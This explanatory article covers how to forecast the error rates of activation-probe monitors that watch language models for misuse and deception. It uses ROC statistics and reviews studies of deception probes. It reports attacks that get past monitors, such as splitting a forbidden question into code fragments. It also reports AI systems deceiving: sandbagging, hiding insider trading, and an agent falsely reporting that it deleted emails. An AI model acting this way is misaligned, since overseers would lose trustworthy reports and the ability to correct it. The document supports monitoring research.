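# Predicting before deployment whether an activation-probe safety monitor will hold up

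## What a probe monitor does and what a forecast of it must say

An activation probe is a small classifier attached to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. It takes the numbers the model computes internally while processing text and outputs a score, which is high when those numbers resemble those from earlier examples of misuse or misbehaviour. A probe monitor is the probe together with a rule that turns scores into alarms. An alarm may block the model's answer or send the exchange to a slower, more expensive check. Developers build the monitor and set its rule before release, using stored examples. They need to know how many innocent users it will disturb after release and how much harm it will let through.

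### From text to score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, typically a list of thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. The builder of a probe usually picks one layer's activations to use, often from near the middle of the stack. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared layers by cross-validation and used layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

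The simplest probe is linear. Let x₁ to xₙ be the activation vectors of the n tokens in a text, w a list of weights of the same length as each vector, and b a single number. The score is

s = b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The probe computes a weighted sum of each token's activations, then averages the sums over the text. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent form, averaging the activation vectors first and then taking one weighted sum. A sigmoid function usually converts the average, s, to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the cases. That number is not necessarily an accurate probability, and McKenzie and colleagues found their probes' scores imperfect in this respect.

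To find w and b, the builder collects texts labelled harmful or harmless, runs each one through the language model and stores the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The language model does not change. Oldfield and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix, a public collection with 86,800 labelled training texts, many of them written by people or programs to get past safeguards. McKenzie and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to write their training examples.

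The labels normally apply to a whole text, while the activations come token by token, so the builder also has to decide how to pool across tokens. Besides averaging, McKenzie and colleagues tried the highest token score, the last token's score, the highest average within a moving window, and averages whose weights depend on the activations. An average can hide a short harmful passage in a long harmless document. A maximum will find the passage, but a single token with an unusually high score can then cause a false alarm for the entire text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by smoothing scores over neighbouring tokens during training.

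The last component is the threshold. If the score exceeds it, the monitor raises an alarm; otherwise nothing happens.

Developers want probes mainly because they require little extra computation. The language model has to compute its activations to answer anyway, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic, which for a linear probe is a few thousand multiplications per token, against tens of billions for a large model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a second language model as the monitor can double the cost of the service if the two models are comparably capable. They put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier's, and McKenzie and colleagues report savings of six orders of magnitude over monitors of similar quality.

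Kramár and colleagues report that Google has put probes that look for cyber misuse into public versions of Gemini. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company runs activation classifiers on every token its models generate in training and evaluation runs with tools. These classifiers are the first stage of a monitoring system that passes concerns on to more compute-intensive automated investigators.

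### Counting the errors

Take an invented service that handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor raises an alarm on 0.1% of the benign exchanges and on 58% of the harmful ones. The counts, rounded, are these:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 58 | 42 | 100 |
| Benign exchanges | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that raise an alarm, here 0.1%. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that raise one, here 58%, and the miss rate is the remaining 42%. False positives and misses correspond to type I and type II errors in hypothesis testing, a parallel that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) draws for language-model monitors. The operating point is the false-positive rate and detection rate at the threshold in use. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The base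 rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 1 exchange in 100,000.

Research on probes more often reports the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A useless probe has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. It can't be calculated from the table because it depends on the order of all the scores rather than on any one threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, objects to using the AUROC to summarize alarm quality because an operator has to run the monitor at one threshold, while the AUROC averages over many that no operator would choose.

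The table also shows what rare harm does to an alarm. Of the 10,058 exchanges that set one off, 58 are harmful, or about 1 in 173. In general, with base rate r, detection rate D and false-positive rate F, the share of alarms that are genuine is

rD / (rD + (1 − r)F)

Raising D to 100% barely helps, because the reviewers would then find 100 harmful exchanges among 10,100 alarms, or about 1 in 101. Cutting F to a tenth of its value while D stays at 58% would make about 1 alarm in 18 genuine. Axelsson made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. An earlier version, Axelsson (1999), estimated that a useful detector needs a rate of around 1 in 100,000. The invented service needs a similar rate, since for half its alarms to be genuine,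 its monitor could raise a false alarm on only about 1 benign exchange in 170,000.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set the thresholds of several classifiers so that they flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a set of ordinary chatbot conversations. Their final system, which combines a probe with a separate text classifier, flagged 0.05% of production traffic. That figure includes correct flags, but when almost every exchange is benign, the overall flag rate is close to the false-positive rate (0.1006% and 0.1% in the table). The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and the number of true positives is proportional to it.

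Whether 10,000 false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks the answer, 10,000 legitimate requests fail. Some groups of users would be affected more than others. In cybersecurity, Kramár and colleagues note, requests from defenders look very much like requests from attackers. If the alarm only sends the exchange to a second, better classifier, that classifier has to examine about one exchange in a thousand, which takes little compute. Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage system, built before they added probes, in which the first stage passed on about 10% of traffic. McKenzie and colleagues make the same distinction between blocking and filtering. Their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%, too few for a monitor whose false alarms directly affect users, but they thought it promising as an initial filter at false-positive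 rates of 20% to 40%. If only alarms go forward, the second stage never receives the harmful exchanges that the probe missed, so the whole system's miss rate cannot fall below the probe's.

### The forecasting question

The forecast starts from a finished probe, a threshold fixed before release and a body of stored data. It must predict what share of benign cases in future traffic will score above the threshold, and what share of harmful cases will. Overall accuracy can't replace these two numbers, because on the invented service a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time.

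The estimates of false alarms and misses also rest on different evidence. Benign text is plentiful, and a developer can often test on text close to what the monitor will see in deployment. Harmful text is scarce, and much of what goes into a test set is written by hired experts or another language model. A developer may therefore have good reason to trust the estimate of false alarms but very little reason to trust the estimate of misses.

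A forecast must also specify what counts as one case. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each score, and it scores an innocent task ten times. If the scores are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gao uses this example to show that a rate measured per row of a dataset does not determine the rate per task, which is what reviewers and users experience. The chance per task could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, depending on how the scores within a task are correlated. At the invented service's rate of 0.1% per exchange, a conversation of twenty independent exchanges would have a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

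Some forecasts are made before anyone has trained the probe. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) addresses the difficulty of telling in advance, from the model or the labels, how good a probe will be. It tested 20 language models with between 32 and a million labels each. The lowest error that a model's probes could reach fell as a power law in model size, and extra labels brought the error down towards that floor. Such laws help a builder decide which model to probe and how many labels to buy. Predicting the operating point in use is a further step that depends on four links between the stored data and future traffic: the shape of the score tails, the sample used to set the threshold, the match between test data and traffic, and the behaviour of attackers.

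The tails matter because a low false-positive rate puts the threshold among the few highest-scoring benign cases, and the AUROC gives almost no information about detection there. A probe that scores 1% of benign cases above every harmful case and the other 99% below every harmful case has an AUROC of 0.99. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold falls inside that top 1%, so the monitor detects nothing. A probe that scores 99% of harmful cases above every benign case and the other 1% below every benign case also has an AUROC of 0.99, but it detects 99% of harmful cases at the same false-positive rate. The invented service's 58% detection rate follows from an AUROC of 0.99 if benign and harmful scores both follow bell curves of equal width. Any forecast of a detection rate from an AUROC relies on an assumption of this kind, stated or not.

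The sample used to set the threshold may be too small. The builder runs the probe on a calibration set of benign examples and looks for a score that only the permitted share of them exceeds. If that share is 0.1% and the set has 1,000 examples, the threshold depends on a single example. Gao calculates the minimum number of examples needed for a guarantee. If the threshold is the highest of m benign scores, more than 5% of all benign cases can exceed it only if all m examples fell in the lower 95% of the distribution. For independent examples, the probability of this is 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5% when m is 59. The same calculation for a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives 2,995. Ten rewordings of one prompt do not count as ten independent examples. Even a threshold that passes this test may miss most harmful cases, because it may be higher than most of their scores too.

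Even a large calibration set represents only the data it came from. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful. Developers can also shift the scores by updating the underlying language model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that benign updates moved the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold while the AUROC changed little. For example, if an update raises every score by the same amount, the cases stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change, but more benign and harmful cases cross the threshold.

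Attackers mainly affect the miss rate. The harmful examples in a stored test are often static attacks, which were disguised without regard to the monitor under test. An adaptive attacker tries an attack, sees whether it gets past the monitor, and revises it. Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks on an earlier Anthropic system that screened text. The attackers broke a forbidden question into fragments, hid the fragments as functions scattered through a piece of code, and asked the model to put them together. A detection rate measured on plainly worded questions is little help in predicting how often a monitor will miss such attacks. Kramár and colleagues say that their improvements to probes do not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Attacks do not change what ordinary users type, so a forecast of false alarms can stay accurate even when the forecast of misses does not. The false-alarm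 forecast becomes unreliable, though, if the developer responds by lowering the threshold or keeps re-estimating it from live traffic that includes the attacks.

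## How signal detection theory turns separation into error rates

The invented service's 58% detection rate was calculated using signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from background noise. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published an early version for engineers in 1954, and Green and Swets wrote a standard textbook for psychologists in 1966. For a probe monitor, harmful text is the signal and benign text is the noise. A developer who knows how far apart the two groups' scores are can calculate the detection rate at any false-positive rate, provided the scores follow the distribution the formula assumes.

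### Two bell curves and a threshold

Suppose a probe's scores on benign texts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ. Its scores on harmful texts follow a curve of the same width with a higher mean, μ₁. The distance between the means, in standard deviations, is

d' = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

The threshold lies some number of standard deviations above the benign mean. Call that number z, and let Φ(x) stand for the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. The false-positive rate is then 1 − Φ(z), so a rate of 0.1% requires z = 3.09. The harmful mean is d' − z standard deviations above the threshold, which gives

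detection rate = Φ(d' − z)

A threshold placed exactly at the harmful mean detects half of all harmful cases.

As the threshold moves from strict to lenient, both rates rise from 0 to 100%. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate along the way produces the ROC curve, and the AUROC is the area beneath it. To get the AUROC from d', take a random harmful score and subtract a random benign one. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference has a mean of μ₁ − μ₀ and a standard deviation of σ√2. The harmful case scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, and the probability of that is

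AUROC = Φ(d' / √2)

Psychologists can measure this probability directly by presenting an observer with a signal sample and a noise sample together and asking which is which. The share of correct answers equals the area under the curve (Swets, 1986, *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*).

An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a d' of 3.29. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 0.20 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the detection rate is Φ(0.20), or 58%. On the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.95 gives a detection rate of 22% and an AUROC of 0.999 gives 90%, so differences in the third decimal place of the AUROC can change the detection rate substantially.

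### When one group's scores are more spread out

There is no general reason for the two curves to have the same width. A benign test set that mixes recipes, homework and computer code may produce widely scattered scores, while harmful examples written from a few templates produce similar ones. Real misuse may be more varied than the templates. Let σ₀ be the standard deviation of the benign scores and σ₁ that of the harmful scores. Describing the probe now takes two numbers:

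a = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ₁

b = σ₀ / σ₁

Write F for the false-positive rate and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of Φ, which turns a share back into a number of standard deviations. For F = 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(F) is −3.09. The threshold is 3.09 benign standard deviations above the benign mean, which is 3.09 × b harmful standard deviations. The same steps as before then give

detection rate = Φ(a + bΦ⁻¹(F))

AUROC = Φ(a / √(1 + b²))

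This is the binormal model. When b is 1, a equals d' and the formulas reduce to the earlier ones. The table shows the detection rates the model predicts for three probes, each with an AUROC of 0.99.

| False-positive rate | b = 0.5 (harmful scores more spread out) | b = 1 (equal spread) | b = 1.5 (benign scores more spread out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| 1% | 92% | 83% | 76% |
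| 0.1% | 85% | 58% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 77% | 33% | 8% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the three probes miss nearly the same share of harmful cases. At 0.1%, the probe with b = 0.5 misses 15% of them and the probe with b = 1.5 misses 67%. When b is 0.5, the threshold is only 1.55 harmful standard deviations above the benign mean, well below the harmful mean at 2.60. When b is 1.5, the benign scores are so spread out that the threshold has to be at 4.64, above the harmful mean at 4.19. d' doesn't distinguish these probes either. When the spreads are unequal, d' is commonly calculated by dividing the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, which gives 3.29 for all three probes.

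Converting both rates with Φ⁻¹ turns the binormal ROC curve into a straight line with intercept a and slope b. Swets collected curves from experimental psychology, medical imaging, information retrieval, weather forecasting, aptitude testing and lie detection, and found that they were close to straight after this conversion, generally with slopes between 0.5 and 1.5. Slopes were between 0.71 and 0.89 for four people watching for a flash of light, about 0.7 in tests of memory for words, and 1.0 to 1.1 in tests of memory for smells. Assuming a slope of 1 for a new probe without measuring it is therefore a considerable risk.

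These experiments provide less evidence about very low false-positive rates. The observers in the flash experiment made nearly 1,200 observations, so a rate of 0.1% would correspond to about one false alarm.

A developer can estimate a and b by computing both rates at several thresholds, converting them with Φ⁻¹ and fitting a line. The raw scores do not have to be normal. Swets points out that the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so both groups only need to be normal after some single order-preserving transformation. Applying a sigmoid to the scores therefore leaves the fitted line unchanged. But it changes the means and standard deviations, so a d' calculated directly from the sigmoid outputs will usually differ from one calculated from the raw scores, and at most one of them can be the right value to use in the formula.

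The binormal model also behaves oddly at its extremes when the spreads differ. Swets considered these aberrations usually small and confined to the edges of the graph, but a monitor with a very low false-positive rate operates at one of those edges. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 and b = 1.5, the formula predicts that the monitor does worse than chance at any false-positive rate below 0.12%, flagging a smaller share of harmful cases than of benign ones.

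### Why only held-out scores count

The formulas apply to a single score per text. A developer could instead measure separation in the full space of activations. One measure is the distance between the average harmful vector and the average benign vector. Another is Fisher's ratio, which takes the scores along some direction and divides the squared difference between the group means by the variance within the groups. When the two groups have equal spreads, this ratio equals d' squared. Its maximum over all directions measures how well the best linear probe can separate the examples.

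Both measures can be badly inflated when there are thousands of dimensions and only hundreds of examples. Suppose the two groups do not differ, and each of p activations varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. With n examples per group, the two averages still differ by chance, by about √(2/n) in each dimension. Across all dimensions, these differences add up to a distance of about √(2p/n), which is 9 standard deviations for 4,096 dimensions and 100 examples per group. A probe that scores texts along the line between the two averages would have a d' of about 9 and an AUROC of practically 1 on its own training examples, but an AUROC of 0.5 on new texts.

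A real difference suffers too, because the chance differences tilt the probe away from the best direction. If the true distance between the groups is Δ standard deviations, this probe's d' is approximately

on training examples: √(Δ² + 2p/n)

on new texts: Δ² / √(Δ² + 2p/n)

If Δ = 3.29, an AUROC of 0.99 is possible. With 100 examples per group, d' is 9.6 on the training examples but only 1.1 on new texts, which gives an AUROC of 0.79 on new texts. With 10,000 examples per group, d' is 3.4 on the training examples and 3.2 on new texts, and the AUROC on new texts is just under 0.99.

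Real activations are correlated, so they have fewer effective dimensions than this calculation assumes. Builders also usually penalise large weights, which limits how closely a probe can fit chance patterns in the training set. Neither removes the problem. Without a penalty, Fisher's ratio can even become infinite, because when the dimensions outnumber the examples, there is normally a direction along which all the harmful training texts get one score and all the benign ones another, leaving no variance within the groups. This would happen even if the labels were assigned at random.

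The estimates of a and b should therefore come from texts that weren't used to fit the weights or to choose the layer and pooling method. This precaution can fail if those texts include near-copies of the training texts. Gao found that 207 of the 969 requests in a public test set for predicting refusals also appeared in the training set, although leaving them out did not lower the probe's AUROC. Held-out texts from the same source also can't reveal a later shift of the whole score distribution, such as one caused by a model update.

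### Extrapolating to false-positive rates too low to measure

A developer with 2,000 held-out benign texts can estimate the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, since about 20 texts score above it. At a 0.01% rate, the expected number is 0.2, which is too few to estimate the threshold this way. The binormal model can still give a detection rate at 0.01% by extending the fitted line, but assuming a different score distribution would give a different rate.

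The best-documented alternative for AI monitors comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers. In *Logit ROCs* (2026), Staley, Bhatt and Stastny propose that at low false-positive rates a monitor's ROC curve is straight when both rates are converted to logits. The logit of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. With D for the detection rate, their model is

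logit(D) = c + k × logit(F)

where c and k are constants fitted to the monitor. This is the curve that results if both groups' scores follow logistic distributions. A logistic distribution looks much like a normal one in the middle but has heavier tails, so extreme scores are more common.

The team found clear evidence for the pattern in BashArena, a test environment for AI agents, across several monitors and attacks. They found some support for it in LinuxArena, a set of 20 software engineering environments, but it did not hold in every setting. The monitors were language models that read an agent's actions and flagged suspicious ones for human audit. Activation probes produce scores differently, so a developer would need to check that the pattern holds for their probe before relying on it.

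Suppose a monitor detects 90% of harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 10%, and 60% at a rate of 1%. We can draw a straight line through these two points on either kind of axis. The lines predict the following detection rates.

| False-positive rate | Straight on normal axes | Straight on logit axes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (measured) | 90% | 90% |
| 3% | 76% | 78% |
| 1% (measured) | 60% | 60% |
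| 0.1% | 31% | 21% |
| 0.01% | 13% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 5% | 0.8% |

Between the measured points, the two lines' predictions never differ by much more than two percentage points. Swets likewise judged that with ordinary amounts of data one can't tell the ROC curve of two equally spread logistic distributions from that of two normal ones. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, however, the normal line predicts a detection rate almost six times as high as the logit line does. On the logit line, each further tenfold cut in the false-positive rate eventually divides the detection rate by a constant, here about 5.6. On the normal line, the divisor is between 2 and 3 over this range and grows slowly.

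Only data from the tail can show which line is better, and most of the extra data can be benign. Suppose the developer has 10,000 independent benign texts and 300 harmful ones. About 10 benign texts score above the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate, so that threshold's position is uncertain. This uncertainty and the sampling error from the harmful texts give the measured detection rate a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. The predictions of 31% and 21% are then only a little over two standard errors apart, even if the two lines are known exactly. With 100,000 benign texts and the same 300 harmful ones, the developer can test at a 0.01% false-positive rate, where the predictions of 13% and 5% are more than three standard errors apart.

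The benign texts also need accurate labels. The probe with an AUROC of 0.99 and equal spreads might be tested on texts labelled benign, of which 1 in 200 is actually harmful. If the developer sets the threshold so that 0.1% of these texts exceed it, nearly all the texts above it will be mislabelled. The true false-positive rate will be about 0.002%, and the detection rate will be 20% instead of the expected 58%. A heavy-looking benign tail may consist of mislabelled texts, so it is worth reading the highest-scoring benign texts before fitting a curve to the tail.

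*Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis in the Presence of an Imperfect Reference* (2026) examined wrong labels and wrong assumptions about the scores by simulating 1,000 datasets, each with imperfect labels and 300 cases in each of two groups. In one scenario, neither of two fixed models matched the true relation between the groups. One tended to underestimate the ROC curve at low false-positive rates, and the other at high ones. A model that looks adequate over most of the curve can therefore be wrong at the false-positive rates where a monitor operates.

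Many distributions besides the normal and logistic could model the scores. *ROC Curve and Precision-Recall* (Salmon, 2026) covers curves for several families, including the Gumbel distribution, which is not symmetric. The Gumbel distribution approximates the largest of many independent values, so it naturally suits a probe that scores a text by its highest-scoring token. If both groups follow Gumbel distributions of equal width and the AUROC is 0.99, the detection rate at a false-positive rate of F is 1 − (1 − F)⁹⁹. At a false-positive rate of 5% that is 99%, better than any of the three binormal probes. At 0.1% it is 9%, far worse than all of them. Real probes will not follow this formula exactly, because the scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, but it shows that the pooling method can affect performance in the tail as well as on average.

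Gao sets a threshold only where the observed benign examples can support it with a stated confidence, which avoids extrapolation. This protects the operator from an unsupported false-alarm rate but provides no forecast for lower rates. A developer who needs one could fit several models and report the range of their predictions. In the worked example, the range would be a detection rate of 5% to 13% at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, though it would not account for distribution shapes that nobody had tried.

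### Which numbers to report

The AUROC barely constrains the detection rate at low false-positive rates because rates below 0.1% take up only one thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. Even if we rule out the extreme cases described earlier by assuming that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm, an AUROC of 0.99 is compatible with any detection rate between 5% and 98% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

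*PSA*, an online post urging alignment researchers to consider alternatives to the AUROC, recommends reporting detection rates at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting the ROC curve with both axes on logarithmic scales. Its author had worked on privacy attacks, which try to extract sensitive facts about people from a system trained on their data. An attack that exposes one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else is a serious breach, but it can have the same AUROC as an attack that does very slightly better than guessing on everyone, which is not a serious breach. According to the post, attacks became easier to compare after privacy researchers adopted low-false-positive metrics.

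Following the recommendation shows how the three binormal probes differ despite having the same AUROC. It also allows a check on the normal model, because the detection rates at false positive rates of 5% and 1% determine a and b, which predict the detection rate at 0.1%. If the measured rate is well below the prediction, the scores probably have a heavier tail than the model assumes, and extending the line to 0.01% would be unwise.

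However, low-false-positive metrics are noisier. With 100 harmful test texts, a measured detection rate of 58% has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, before allowing for uncertainty about the threshold. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) argues that detection at a single false-positive rate is often too sensitive to noise, and uses a compromise called log-space AUROC. This is the area under the ROC curve with false-positive rates plotted on a logarithmic scale, here from 0.1% to 10%, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The metric comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues of probes that detect attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. On a scale where a perfect monitor scores 1, the three binormal probes score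 about 0.92, 0.81 and 0.72.

Another compromise is to compare cases as the AUROC does, but more of them at once. *a generalization of roc auc for binary classifiers* proposes the probability that N positive cases all score above M negative ones, which is the ordinary AUROC when N and M are both 1. With one harmful case and 999 benign ones, this probability is the average detection rate of a monitor whose threshold is the highest of 999 benign scores. That monitor's false-positive rate averages 0.1%, so this version of the metric concentrates on the relevant, low-false-positive end of the ROC curve.

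Other common summaries also make assumptions about the scores. Swets's companion article, *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, proposed judging each index by the ROC curve it implies. Accuracy is one example. On a test set that is half harmful and half benign, the equal-spread probe with an AUROC of 0.99 is 95% accurate at a false-positive rate of 5%. If its accuracy stayed at 95% at every threshold, it would detect 90.1% of harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Under the normal model, it detects 58%.

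The choice of metric can also affect which probe a developer builds. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal-predicting probe specifically to perform well at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so a developer selecting by AUROC would have rejected it. But at the threshold set for a 10% false-positive limit, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result came from test data that Gao had already inspected, and a similar attempt with a 5% limit lowered detection from 72% to 57%. Training for low false-positive rates is therefore not reliably better, perhaps because few examples fall in that range.

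The AUROC is still useful early in development. It uses all the scores, so it stays fairly stable when harmful examples are few, which makes it a reasonable first screen for layers and pooling methods on the same dataset. A low AUROC can also rule a probe out. With an AUROC of 0.80, and the same assumption that higher scores never mean less risk, detection at a false-positive rate of 0.1% cannot exceed about 60%. Under the equal-spread normal model, it would be 3%.

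The ordinary AUROC may also be adequate when false alarms do little harm. The generalised metric came out of work on a Redwood Research classifier that had to catch nearly every passage describing an injury, and the project could tolerate discarding a lot of harmless text. The ordinary AUROC was good enough there, and the project never tried the new metric.

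## Deception and cheating probes tested on new situations

The formulas above assume that the developer has held-out examples resembling the cases the monitor will be used on. Developers rarely have such examples for deception, because there are few confirmed cases of a language model strategically misleading people. They instead train probes on staged lies and hope that real ones look similar. Researchers have tested such probes on many kinds of lies absent from the training data, with very uneven results.

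### From simple facts to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a probe for Llama-3.3-70B on pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair contained the same simple statement, for example about blue whales, but one prompt asked the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and the other a dishonest one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method writes the statement into the model's reply and ignores the last five tokens, so the probe cannot rely on whether the finished statement is true and has to detect the effect of the instruction.

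The test scenarios were more elaborate. In one, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and must decide whether to report this honestly. In a follow-up, the trader has already hidden the insider trading and is asked about it directly. Another tells the model to underperform deliberately on some tasks (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. At a threshold that gave 1% false positives on ordinary chat, it detected 95% to 99% of deceptive replies. The team still judged this insufficient for a robust defence.

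These two results use different benign examples. The AUROC compares lies with honest replies in similar scenarios, whereas the threshold comes from chat unrelated to deception. The detection rate at that threshold therefore leaves open how many honest traders would set off an alarm, and the AUROC does little to settle it. Whenever an honest reply scores above the threshold and a lie scores below it, the pair is in the wrong order, so

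false-positive rate × miss rate ≤ 1 − AUROC

With an AUROC of 0.96 and a miss rate of 5%, the false-positive rate among the honest replies could be as high as 80%.

### How the benign examples change the result

The table uses an invented probe whose scores follow bell curves of equal width. Lies score 4 standard deviations above ordinary chat on average, so a threshold set for 1% false positives on chat detects 95% of lies. The table shows what happens when honest replies come from a setting that naturally produces higher scores than chat does.

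| Average score of honest replies, in standard deviations above chat | False-positive rate at the chat threshold | AUROC | Detection rate if the threshold is reset for 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.998 | 95% |
| 1 | 9% | 0.983 | 75% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.921 | 37% |

The probe and the lies are identical in all three rows.

Natarajan and colleagues found evidence that some honest text does score high. A probe trained with the original pair of prompts flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, which had been told to protect the company's reputation even if that meant leaving things out. They tentatively suggest that the probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

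*Did you lie?* (2026) applied the original probe to 31 language models, with each threshold set to flag 1% of replies to Alpaca, a set of everyday requests. On a separate dataset of varied lies and honest replies, the median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies not flagged, was 0.84. That score could mean that the probe detected 69% of lies with 1% false positives, or every lie with 32% false positives. A forecast of 1% false positives and at least 95% detection would therefore have been wrong for a typical model.

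Ordinary chat is the right comparison for predicting how often a chatbot's users will trigger false alarms. It is a poor comparison for services that write fiction or speak for companies, and for AI agents, which use software tools to work through multi-step tasks.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on everyday jobs such as returning a purchase. They labelled a run deceptive if the agent's report materially misled the user. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted all the eligible email threads. The team replayed transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained probes on its activations. On Gemini's runs, the probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. If the scores for deceptive and honest runs followed bell curves with equal spread, the probe would detect about 71% of deceptive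 runs at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, it detected 7 of 37 (19%, with a margin of error from about 10% to 34%).

Detection rose to 57% at a false-positive rate of 2% and to 100% at 5%. Because these false-positive rates are per neutral turn and the detection rates are per run, the comparison with the bell-curve prediction is only rough. The inequality above implies that at most about 2.6% of the other runs raised an alarm at the strictest threshold, where the probe missed 81% of deceptive runs. It sets no limit at the loosest threshold, where the probe missed none. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, and each turn could raise a false alarm, so the probe may have flagged far more than 5% of honest runs at the loosest threshold.

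### Other kinds of lies

Natarajan and colleagues tested the original recipe on Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model, and got an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, but 0.374 on a set of lies told under pressure about well-known facts. Probes trained separately on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception.

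Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of layer and the choice of training facts accounted for less than 3% each. Picking the best of 16 kinds of instruction for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but the team needed the test results to do this. A single probe chosen on a small validation set averaged only 0.721. Developers can't count on more varied training pairs to fix the problem. When *Did you lie?* tried Natarajan and colleagues' more varied training data on its 31 models, the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

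Training a probe on more examples of one kind of lie may not help it detect other kinds. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained probes for four models on replies to true-or-false questions, where the prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. The AUROC averaged 0.99 on new statements of the same kind and 0.67 on other kinds of lies. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, the first figure kept rising with more data while the second fell slightly, so a developer who ran only the first test would have missed the decline. Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that the probe partly learns to detect the instruction to lie, which is absent in some other settings.

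In the worst cases, a probe ranks lies below honest replies. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on honest replies and outright fabrications, then tested them on cases where the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.13. Reversing its scores would have given 0.87, but nobody could know to do that without labelled examples. A separate probe, trained on half of this test set using activations from a follow-up question about deception, reached 0.95 on the other half. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the original linear probe caught 99% of lies in the convincing game and essentially none of the denials.

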